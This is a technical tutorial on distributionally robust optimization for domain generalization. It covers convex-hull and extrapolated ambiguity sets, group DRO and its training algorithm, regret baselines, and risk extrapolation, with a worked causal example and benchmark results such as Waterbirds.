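# Convex-hull and extrapolated ambiguity sets built from training environments

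## Choosing which unseen environments to guard against

In domain generalization, an analyst trains a model on data from several sources and then uses it on a source that supplied none of that data. For example, a hospital might install a model built on other hospitals' records. Its patients, equipment and habits differ from theirs, and the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome may differ too. One response is to fix in advance a set of distributions that the new source might follow, then choose the model with the best worst-case performance over that set. The analyst can build this set from the training sources, either as mixtures of them or as weighted combinations that extend beyond the mixtures.

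### The task

The training data come from $m$ labelled environments. An environment $e$ is a data source with its own joint distribution $P_e$ of inputs $X$ and target $Y$, and "labelled" means that the analyst knows which environment each data point came from. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the example of records from ten countries, where the environments of interest are those ten and every other country.

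In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used nine intensive care databases from the United States, Europe and China, covering about 400,000 patients. The databases differ in the hardware and software that record vital signs, how readily doctors prescribe certain drugs, which patients they include, and which variables they contain. For most experiments, the researchers kept three databases out of training because they expected these to differ most: one with sparse records, one from a children's hospital, and one restricted to patients with a suspected infection. An analyst must also decide how finely to divide the data. For example, the largest database, eICU, pools 207 American hospitals, which an analyst could treat as one environment or as 207.

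The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

For a model that predicts blood lactate under squared loss, the risk in the Amsterdam database is the mean squared error over Amsterdam's patients. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default in machine learning, minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data, so each environment is weighted by its size. If each patient stay counted once, eICU's 188,257 stays would have about eight times the weight of Amsterdam's 22,897, regardless of what the next hospital is like.

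Some assumption about the next hospital is unavoidable. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, begin from the fact that generalization under distribution shift is impossible without one. An ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ puts the assumption in a form one can optimize against. It is the set of test distributions over which the analyst minimizes the worst-case risk:

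$$\min_f \; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea of an ambiguity set to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contains every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Later work often uses a ball instead, which contains all distributions within some statistical distance of the observed one.

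A ball-shaped ambiguity set extends equally far in every direction. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, object that a ball wide enough to include one distant but plausible environment also includes many implausible ones, and that guarding against all of them makes the predictions too cautious. Data from several environments help because the differences between them show which directions the distribution tends to move in.

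The ambiguity set is also called a "perturbation set", "robustness set" or "uncertainty set". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe it as the playable region of an adversary who picks the test environment after the learner has picked a predictor. They also doubt that worst-case performance is always the right goal. Nobody expects an adversary to choose the hospital where a predictor is used, and a predictor tuned to the worst environment in a large set may be less accurate in all the ordinary ones. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the size of the set than to the method, since a smaller set sacrifices less accuracy.

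### Weighting distributions and weighting risks

A convex combination $\sum_e \lambda_e P_e$ of the environments $P_1,\dots,P_m$ is a mixture whose weights $\lambda_e$ are nonnegative and sum to one, such as a test population with 30% of its patients from hospital A and 70% from hospital B. The convex hull is the set of all such mixtures. The weights in an affine combination also sum to one, but some may be negative. For example, weights of $-1$ on A and $2$ on B give a point on the line from A through B, twice as far from A as B is. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) guards against the convex hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduced minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) and a variance-penalty version called V-REx. MM-REx allows weights down to a chosen negative limit.

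Both methods work with risks and never construct a combined distribution. They can do so because risk is linear in the distribution. Hold the predictor fixed. The loss at a point $(x,y)$ is then a fixed number, the same in every environment, and the distribution enters only through how heavily it weights that point. Hence

$$\int \ell(f(x),y)\, d\Big(\sum_e \lambda_e P_e\Big) \;=\; \sum_e \lambda_e \int \ell(f(x),y)\, dP_e \;=\; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

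This step does not require the weights to be positive. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the geometry with an input that takes the values 0, 1 and 2 and a target that takes the values 0 and 1. These values give six possible outcomes, so an environment is a point with six coordinates.

To put numbers on it, suppose that in both environments the outcomes $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have probability 0.30 each, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ have 0.05 each. The environments differ only in how they split the remaining 0.30 between $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. A classifier that outputs 1 when $X=1$ and 0 otherwise has these error rates:

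| Weights on A and B | P(2,0) | P(2,1) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| −1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| −4 and 5 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Each error rate in the last three rows is the same whether one sums the errors under the combined distribution or applies the weights directly to 0.20 and 0.25. The weights $-1$ and $2$ give a valid probability distribution that is more extreme than either training environment. The weights $-4$ and $5$ give one outcome a negative probability, so the result is a signed measure, a generalized distribution that has total mass one but may give some outcomes negative probability. No hospital can have such a distribution, but the weighted risk is still well defined. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore prefer to describe extrapolation as a reweighting of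 risks.

Linearity holds for any performance measure that averages losses over individual examples, such as squared error, log loss or error rate. It fails for measures that compare examples with one another, such as the area under the ROC curve, a standard score in medical prediction. The area under the curve for a mixture of two hospitals is generally not the weighted average of the values for each hospital.

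### Causes, interventions and the running example

Weights describe where a test distribution may lie but not why environments differ. A structural causal model explains the differences as the result of interventions. In this model, each variable has a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another. An intervention changes the mechanism or the noise of one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

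The running example adapts a three-variable model from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ have mean zero and variances $t$ and $s$, and $X_1$ has mean zero and variance 1. So $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. One may think of $X_1$ as the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, $Y$ as the patient's true pressure, and $X_2$ as the reading on a bedside monitor. The number $s$ is then the monitor's measurement error, which depends on the make of the device. Replacing one monitor with a noisier one is an intervention on $X_2$. So is the drastic case that Arjovsky and colleagues mention, in which $X_2$ takes the value one million for everybody.

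The predictor is $f_b = (1-b)X_1 + bX_2$. Substituting $X_2 = X_1 + N_Y + N_2$ gives $f_b = X_1 + bN_Y + bN_2$, so the error is

$$Y - f_b = (1-b)N_Y - bN_2 .$$

The two noise terms are independent, and the risk under squared loss is therefore

$$R(b) = t(1-b)^2 + s\,b^2 .$$

The cause $X_1$ contains none of the noise in $Y$, while the effect $X_2$ contains that noise plus its own, and $b$ determines how the predictor weights the two. Requiring the coefficients to sum to one does not raise the lowest achievable risk, because the risk of a general predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ has an extra term $(1-a_1-a_2)^2$, and setting $a_1 = 1-a_2$ removes it without changing the other terms.

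Environment 1 has $t=1$ and $s=1$. Environment 2 has $t=1$ and $s=2$. Their risks are

$$R_1(b) = (1-b)^2 + b^2, \qquad R_2(b) = (1-b)^2 + 2b^2 .$$

When each environment contributes the same number of data points, ERM minimizes the average risk, $(1-b)^2 + 1.5\,b^2$. Setting the derivative $-2(1-b) + 3b$ to zero gives $b = 0.4$. This predictor has risk 0.52 in environment 1 and 0.68 in environment 2.

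The causal predictor uses only the direct causes of $Y$, through the mechanism that generates $Y$. Here it is $f = X_1$, or $b = 0$. Its risk is $t = 1$ in both environments and for any other value of $s$, because $s$ appears in the risk formula only multiplied by $b^2$. It does clearly worse than ERM on the training data. Its advantage appears only when $s$ grows, since the risk of any other $b$ rises with $s$ without bound. *Causal Regularization* (2022) shows more generally that, in linear models where shifts never act directly on the target, the causal coefficients have the same risk under every shift, and for any other coefficients some sequence of shifts makes the risk arbitrarily large.

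An invariant predictor is a related but separate notion. Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor invariant if it is built on a representation of the inputs for which the same final regression is optimal in every environment. With $X_1$ alone as the representation, the best coefficient is 1 in both environments. With $X_2$ alone, it is 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/2 in environment 2. With both inputs, the best pair of coefficients changes from (1/2, 1/2) in environment 1 to (2/3, 1/3) in environment 2. Of these three predictors, only the one using $X_1$ alone is invariant, and in this model it is also the causal predictor. A constant prediction is also invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but it is of little use.

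Invariance in this sense does not imply equal risk. In the original version of the example, Arjovsky and colleagues set the noise variance of $Y$ to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient on $X_1$ alone is still 1 in both, but the resulting predictor's risk is 10 and 20 respectively. Methods that compare risks across environments can therefore reject a predictor that is invariant by this definition.

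The next table follows the two candidate predictors into environments outside the training data.

| Environment | Risk of causal predictor (b = 0) | Risk of pooled ERM (b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1, s = 1 (training) | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| t = 1, s = 2 (training) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| t = 1, s = 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| t = 1, s = 10 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| t = 4, s = 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

### Two questions about one's own data

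**Which mechanisms vary across the environments?** In the running example, only the monitor varies. If the noise in $Y$ itself rises to $t = 4$, the causal predictor is much the worse of the two (last row of the table). The training environments give no protection against that change, because both have $t = 1$, and any weights that sum to one leave $t$ at 1. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) similarly points out that if the inputs have equal means in all training environments, affine combinations cannot reach an intervention that moves the mean.

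Bühlmann gives two conditions under which the causal predictor minimizes the worst-case risk over arbitrarily strong changes in the inputs: no environment acts directly on $Y$, and none alters the mechanism that produces $Y$. When the first condition fails, the robust answer can be far from the causal one. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) simulates two environments in which a hidden variable affects both $X_1$ and $Y$, and the second environment shifts $Y$ as well as the inputs. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the paper's robust estimator, pushed to its limit, tends to (0.44, −0.92), with the larger weight on $X_2$, an effect of $Y$.

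Analysts usually have to decide from subject knowledge which mechanisms vary, but measurement can help. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. They reweighted the training data to imitate a change in one mechanism at a time, either how the scanner produces the image or how the annotator marks it, and averaged over the order of the changes. For a new annotator, annotation accounted for 7.4% on a standard overlap score and image acquisition for 1.6%. For a new centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. These are rough indications, because the spread around each figure is larger than the figure. The method also needs a known causal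 graph and data from the place of deployment, though an analyst without deployment data could still run it between pairs of training environments.

**How much further may those mechanisms vary at test time?** Training data show the direction of past variation but cannot determine how large future variation will be. Kostin and colleagues ask the user to bound both the magnitude and the direction of the shift. Londschien and colleagues use a single number that scales up the differences already present between hospitals. MM-REx similarly limits how negative the weights may be. In the running example, the better predictor depends on this limit. If no future monitor has a noise variance above 4, ERM's $b = 0.4$ is never worse than the causal predictor. Above 4, it is worse by 0.16 for each additional unit of variance.

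## Guarding against every mixture of the training environments

If the next hospital's patients are a mixture of those in the training hospitals, in unknown proportions, then the convex hull of the training distributions contains the new distribution. Group DRO minimizes the worst-case risk over that hull. Although the hull contains infinitely many mixtures, computing the worst case requires only the $m$ training risks.

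### The worst mixture is a single environment

Hold the predictor $f$ fixed and let $M$ be its largest training risk. A mixture's risk is the weighted average of the training risks, and for nonnegative weights that sum to one,

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;\le\; \sum_e \lambda_e M \;=\; M .$$

The mixture with all its weight on the worst environment has risk exactly $M$. For every predictor, then, the worst case over the hull equals the largest training risk, and the two minimization problems have the same solutions:

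$$\min_f \; \max_{\lambda_e \ge 0,\; \sum_e \lambda_e = 1} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) \;=\; \min_f \; \max_e \; R_e(f).$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, justify this step using the fact from linear programming that a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. The mixtures of three hospitals form a triangle with the hospitals at its corners. The inequality requires nonnegative weights because multiplying $R_e(f) \le M$ by a negative number reverses it.

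Testing also becomes simpler. In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's worst-case risk over the whole hull using new samples from only the training environments.

In the running example, $R_2(b) - R_1(b) = b^2$, so environment 2 has the larger risk at every nonzero $b$. Group DRO therefore minimizes $R_2$ alone. Setting the derivative $-2(1-b) + 4b$ to zero gives $b = 1/3$, which is the ordinary least squares solution for environment 2. The risks in environments 1 and 2 are 0.556 and 0.667, compared with 0.52 and 0.68 for pooled ERM.

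This predictor still puts a third of its weight on $X_2$, the monitor reading. With a monitor of noise variance $s$, its risk is $(4+s)/9$, which exceeds the causal predictor's risk of 1 when $s$ is above 5. For ERM, the threshold was 4. Group DRO is therefore slightly more robust than ERM to worse monitors, as a by-product of fitting the worse of the two training monitors.

### The training algorithm

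One could minimize the largest risk by measuring every environment's risk, taking a gradient step on the worst one, and repeating. An earlier group DRO algorithm did pick the worst group outright at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_e$ for each environment and changes the weights gradually. All weights start at $1/m$. Each iteration has four steps:

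1. Pick an environment $e$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply that environment's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again sum to one.
4. Move the model parameters $\theta$ by $-\eta_\theta\, q_e \nabla \ell$, a gradient step scaled by the environment's new weight.

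The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. An environment with persistently high losses gains weight, so the model's steps on its examples get larger. In practice Sagawa and colleagues use small batches and momentum, and the running time is within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

To follow one round by hand, we replace the random examples with exact risks and update both environments at once. We start the running example at the ERM solution $b = 0.4$ with weights 0.5 and 0.5, and take $\eta_q = 1$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.1$. The risks are 0.52 and 0.68, so the weights become $0.5\,e^{0.52} = 0.841$ and $0.5\,e^{0.68} = 0.987$. Dividing by their sum gives 0.460 and 0.540. The derivatives of the two risks at $b = 0.4$ are $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and their weighted sum is $0.032$. The new value is $b = 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.032 \approx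 0.397$.

Each further round multiplies the ratio of environment 2's weight to environment 1's by $e^{b^2}$. Since $b$ falls toward 1/3 but stays above it, this factor is at least about 1.12. After 30 rounds, environment 2 has more than 28 times the weight of environment 1.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the parameters over $T$ iterations has an expected error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The number of examples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows like $m^2 \log m / \epsilon^2$. As *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) notes, the weights only scale the gradient and don't affect which environment supplies the next example, so the algorithm keeps sampling environments that hardly matter and its gradient estimates are noisy. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches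 to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, draw one example from every environment in each round and need only about $m \log m / \epsilon^2$ examples, which is close to the theoretical minimum. With nine hospitals, their method needs roughly one-ninth as many examples.

### Group DRO as reweighted ERM

Step 4 of the algorithm trains on a weighted average of losses whose weights change during training. Once the weights settle, the model is at a stationary point of a fixed weighted average. Group DRO solutions have this property regardless of how they are found, which limits what the method can learn.

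Arjovsky and colleagues prove it for a slightly more general objective, the maximum of $R_e(f) - r_e$, where each $r_e$ is a constant baseline chosen for environment $e$. Plain group DRO has all baselines at zero. Write the problem with an extra variable $M$: minimize $M$ subject to $R_e(f) - r_e \le M$ for every $e$. The Lagrangian, with a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for each constraint, is

$$L(f, M, \lambda) = M + \sum_e \lambda_e \big(R_e(f) - r_e - M\big).$$

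At a solution the derivatives vanish. The derivative in $M$ gives $\sum_e \lambda_e = 1$, and the derivative in $f$ gives

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R_e(f) = 0 .$$

The baselines are constants, so they drop out of the second equation. The multipliers are nonnegative and sum to one, so they are mixture weights, and $f$ is a stationary point of the risk on that mixture. Only environments with the largest adjusted risk can have a positive weight.

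This derivation requires a constraint qualification, a technical condition that rules out degenerate constraints. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, avoid this condition with a geometric argument. They consider the convex hull of the gradients of the $m$ risks at a local group DRO solution. If the hull did not contain zero, a plane would separate it from zero, so some direction would have a positive inner product with every gradient. A small step in the opposite direction would then lower every risk, including the largest, which contradicts the assumption that the point was a local minimum. The hull therefore contains zero, which is the equation above.

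If every risk is convex in the model's parameters, a stationary point is a global minimum. Each group DRO solution is then an ERM solution on some mixture of the training environments. So group DRO can find the causal predictor only if ERM would find it on some mixture.

The running example shows how narrow the range is. A mixture with share $\lambda$ of environment 2 has risk $(1-b)^2 + (1+\lambda)b^2$, the same as a monitor with noise variance $1+\lambda$. Its minimizer is

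$$b = \frac{1}{2+\lambda},$$

which runs from 1/2 when $\lambda = 0$ to 1/3 when $\lambda = 1$. ERM on equal shares and group DRO both lie in this interval, and the causal value $b = 0$ lies outside it. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original version, where the noise variance of $Y$ is 10 or 20 and that of $X_2$ is 1, every mixture's best $b$ lies between 10/11 and 20/21. Reweighting those two environments leaves almost all the weight on the effect.

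The equivalence does not simplify training, because the right weights depend on the solution. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with the common practice of giving every group equal total weight. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that a model must classify as agreeing, contradicting or neither, accuracy on the worst group was 64.8% with equal weighting, 66.4% with plain ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal weighting had overfitted the rare group at the expense of the others.

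An ambiguity set may contain infinitely many basic distributions, for instance one for every small distortion of an image. The convex hull of infinitely many gradients need not be closed, so the separation argument shows only that, for any positive tolerance, some mixture has a gradient smaller than that tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, these mixtures may not converge to any distribution. Słowik and Bottou give the example of all normal distributions with variance 1, whose mixtures can spread ever more evenly over the real line, although no uniform distribution on the line exists. They recover the full result for tight families, under some smoothness conditions on the loss. A family is tight if, for any small $\epsilon$, a single bounded region holds at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability under every member. Images have bounded pixel values, so any family of image distributions is tight.

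When losses are non-convex, as in neural networks, the group DRO solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the risks but need not minimize it. Słowik and Bottou use two risks in one parameter $w$, essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$. At $w=0$ both equal 0.76, and a step either way raises one of them, so $w=0$ minimizes the maximum. The average of the two falls in both directions and is about 0.12 at $w=2$. The group DRO solution is therefore a local maximum of the average, and training on the reweighted data would move away from it. Sagawa and colleagues have a similar two-point example, in which group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

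The equivalence can therefore fail when the losses are non-convex. Słowik and Bottou expect this to matter little for large networks, whose loss surfaces along the training path tend to be flat except in a few directions that curve upward, but they say this needs more evidence. The gradient equation still holds without convexity, so the solution still balances the training environments' gradients with no negative weights.

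### Environments with unequal noise

Group DRO compares raw risks, which include noise that no predictor can remove. If one hospital records the outcome carelessly, its risk may stay the largest whatever the model does. Group DRO then lowers that risk slightly even if doing so greatly raises the risk at other hospitals. In the running example, which is a mild case, environment 2 has the noisier monitor, so group DRO gives environment 1 no weight.

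The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $r_e$ from each risk. One choice is the variance of $Y$ in the environment, which turns the objective into maximizing the smallest explained variance across environments. Another is the lowest risk that any predictor in the model class can achieve in that environment. Subtracting this baseline gives the predictor's regret, the extra risk from using one model everywhere instead of the best model for that environment. Freni and colleagues show that if the model class contains every environment's true regression function, changing the noise levels does not change which predictor minimizes the largest regret.

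Regret is not linear in the distribution, because the lowest achievable risk depends on the mixture. Freni and colleagues prove that the worst regret still occurs at a corner, meaning a single training environment. The risk of any fixed competitor $g$ is linear in the mixture weights. The lowest achievable risk is the minimum of these linear functions over all $g$, so it is concave. Regret is a linear function minus this concave one, so it is convex. A convex function on the set of mixtures never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the corners, so regret is largest at a corner.

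In the running example, the lowest achievable risks are 1/2 and 2/3, and the regrets are $2(b-\tfrac12)^2$ and $3(b-\tfrac13)^2$. The larger of the two regrets is smallest where they are equal, at $b = 1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.408$.

| Baselines for environments 1 and 2 | b | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| Variance of Y: 2 and 2 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
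| Lowest achievable risk: 0.5 and 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.517 | 0.684 |
| Risks of pooled ERM: 0.52 and 0.68 | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.680 |

The variance of $Y$ is the same in both environments, so subtracting it does not change the predictor. Regret gives environment 1 influence again, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and moves the predictor slightly further from the causal one than ERM does, because regret measures distance from each environment's own best predictor and both of those use $X_2$. The last row illustrates a converse by Słowik and Bottou, that any local minimum of a mixture's risk is also a local group DRO solution if the baselines equal the environments' risks at that minimum. Choosing baselines therefore amounts to choosing mixture weights, and no choice can take $b$ outside the interval from 1/3 to 1/2.

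The benefit can be large when noise levels differ sharply. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, construct two distributions, one noiseless and one quite noisy, and two candidate predictors. The predictor that minimizes the largest risk has a worst-case regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the other. They add that neither method's choice is necessarily better in every environment.

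The lowest achievable risk is usually unknown, as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) points out. Słowik and Bottou advise training a separate model for each environment and checking its risk before using that risk as the baseline. If a model trained for one hospital performs unacceptably there, a model that must serve every hospital will not fix the problem, and the analyst should investigate the data instead.

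Zhang and colleagues handle outlying environments without baselines by minimizing the average of the $k$ largest risks. This caps each environment's weight at $1/k$, so no single environment can dominate the objective. With two environments and $k=2$, the objective reduces to the plain average, which gives $b=0.4$ in the running example.

### When the hull is the right set

The hull fits a deployment where known groups keep their internal distributions and only their proportions change. Its contents depend heavily on how the analyst divides the data. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow photographs from two countries, with a green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. If the countries are the environments, the hull contains only pasture shares between 80% and 90%. Making each pairing of animal and background its own environment extends that range to every share from zero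 to 100%, including the case where all cows stand on sand. Group DRO can then discourage reliance on the background, but someone must first identify the background as a problem and label it in the training images.

Group DRO is also useful when only the inputs shift, which is called covariate shift. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will be most accurate where the data are dense. If a small second environment has its inputs elsewhere on the curve, pooled ERM may fit it poorly, and group DRO will tilt the line toward it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* credits group DRO with robustness to covariate shift, but not with finding relations that stay invariant across environments. Group DRO's guarantee holds whichever part of the distribution changes, as long as the test distribution is a mixture of the training environments. In the running example, that means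 monitors with noise variances between 1 and 2.

When the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the guarantee extends beyond mixtures. Freni and colleagues show that the largest training regret then also bounds the regret in any new environment whose regression function (the average of $Y$ given $X$) is a weighted average of the training ones, with nonnegative weights. The model class must contain these averages. The same holds for squared error only if the noise variance is also constant, since a new environment could otherwise be noisier than the training ones.

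An analyst who has unlabelled inputs from the new hospital can use a smaller set. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses the new hospital's input distribution and lets only the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ vary over the mixtures. If the input distribution does not shift, the two sets are the same.

The choice of model can matter as much as the objective. Freni and colleagues simulated three environments that differed in their inputs and in the relation to be learned, and measured each method's average squared distance from the ideal minimax predictor. A random forest trained to minimize the largest risk had an error of 2.25, while a neural network trained by group DRO, which has the same objective, had an error of 11.88. An ordinary random forest had an error of 6.97.

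### Waterbirds and regularization

The best-known test of group DRO is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The environments, which they call groups, are the four combinations of bird type and background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that classifies birds by background does well on average but badly on that group.

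With standard settings, a large network classified every training image correctly under both ERM and group DRO. Once every training loss is near zero, so is the largest, and reweighting has little effect. The models still failed on unseen images from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameters ten thousand times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early.

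| Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group in test data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong parameter penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the strong penalty, neither model could fit all the training data. Even in training, ERM reached only 35.7% accuracy on the rare group, while group DRO reached 97.5% on its worst group. Accuracy still fell more between training and test for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ a tuned constant. This term is a baseline with the opposite sign, and it adds more to the loss of smaller groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

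Later theory explained the need for regularization. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that for linear models with more parameters than examples, and for very wide networks, a broad class of reweighting methods that includes group DRO reaches essentially the same model as ERM. In the linear case with squared error, the gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input vector, so parameters that start at zero stay in the span of the inputs under any weighting. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that span fits all the data, and every method that fits the data perfectly must reach it. The paper adds that regularization helps only when it is strong enough to lower average training performance noticeably. *Contextures* (2025) restates the result.

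Real networks do not follow this theory exactly. With standard settings, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM on the worst group in Waterbirds, although both fitted the training data perfectly. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, both scored 41.1% on the worst group, which is consistent with the theory.

More recent comparisons also suggest that group DRO has little advantage over simpler methods. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) reports results on eight datasets from SubpopBench, a benchmark of worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.1% for ERM, 78.6% for group DRO, 86.9% for a fixed reweighting and 91.0% for DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer. Averaged over the eight datasets, fixed reweighting scored 68.7%, group DRO 67.4% and ERM 57.6%. Most of the gain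 over ERM thus seems to come from giving rare groups more weight, and adapting the weights during training seems to add little on average. MultiNLI is again the exception, with group DRO at 76.0% and fixed reweighting at 68.8%.

### Pairing experts with environments

Group DRO trains one predictor for all environments, which may be a poor compromise when their best predictors differ. Jeong and colleagues' extension, MEDRO, gives each environment its own expert, a final layer on top of features that all the experts share. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the risk of expert $i$ on data from environment $j$. With $m$ environments there are $m^2$ such risks, and MEDRO minimizes

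$$\sum_{i} R_{i,i} \;+\; \gamma \max_{\Lambda} \sum_{i,j} \lambda_{i,j} R_{i,j},$$

where the weights $\lambda_{i,j}$ are nonnegative and sum to one. The first term keeps each expert good at its own environment. By the corner argument, the second term is $\gamma$ times the single worst pairing, so an expert pays for failing on another environment's data. Training follows Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm with $m^2$ weights in place of $m$. At test time nobody knows which expert applies, so the model averages their outputs or uses a small gating network to weight them.

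Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set. It has more weights, but every $R_{i,j}$ is still an average over data from a training environment, and it adds no new distribution of $X$ and $Y$. In the running example, suppose the experts are two predictors $f_{b_1}$ and $f_{b_2}$, and $\gamma = 0.5$, the value at which worst-group accuracy peaked in their tests on Waterbirds and CelebA. The solution for expert 2 is $b_2 = 1/3$. The worst pairing is expert 1 on environment 2, so expert 1 minimizes $R_1(b_1) + 0.5\,R_2(b_1)$, which gives $b_1 = 3/7$. Averaging the two predictions gives $b = 0.381$, which is still inside the interval that ordinary reweighting can reach. Jeong and colleagues argue that MEDRO's shared features become approximately invariant when all the pairings have nearly equal risk. That condition fails here because the four risks range from 0.51 to 0.69.

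MEDRO's gains are modest but are not due only to having several experts. On the same eight SubpopBench datasets, MEDRO averaged 69.5% worst-group accuracy, or 70.0% with gating. A control with the same number of experts, each trained by ordinary group DRO, averaged 67.8%. On Waterbirds, MEDRO reached 83.8%, above group DRO but below fixed reweighting. The gain was larger on Camelyon17, where a model must detect tumour tissue in slides from a hospital absent from training. MEDRO reached 87.8% accuracy on this task, and group DRO reached 68.4%. ERM reached 84.2% when it started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs.

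## Allowing negative weights on environments

With nonnegative weights, no reweighting of the two training monitors moves $b$ below 1/3, while the causal value is 0. Negative weights remove this limit. Weights of 2 on environment 2 and −1 on environment 1 give

$$2R_2 - R_1 = R_2 + (R_2 - R_1),$$

which is the risk in environment 2 plus the amount by which it exceeds the risk in environment 1. A predictor that got worse between the two monitors pays for that deterioration twice. The underlying assumption is that new environments differ from the training environments in the same directions in which these already differ from one another, but by more.

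### The minimax objective

MM-REx keeps the minimax problem of group DRO and lowers the floor on the weights from 0 to $-\tau$:

$$\min_f \; \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge -\tau} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

The number $\tau$ is the extrapolation amount. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* writes the floor as $\lambda_{\min}$, which equals $-\tau$.

To solve the inner maximization, add $\tau$ to every weight. The shifted weights $\mu_e = \lambda_e + \tau$ are nonnegative and sum to $1 + m\tau$, and the objective becomes

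$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e = \sum_e \mu_e R_e - \tau \sum_e R_e .$$

The last term does not depend on the weights. The first is largest when the worst environment has all of $\mu$, by the same inequality that solved group DRO. Hence

$$\max_{\lambda} \sum_e \lambda_e R_e \;=\; (1+m\tau)\max_e R_e \;-\; \tau \sum_e R_e .$$

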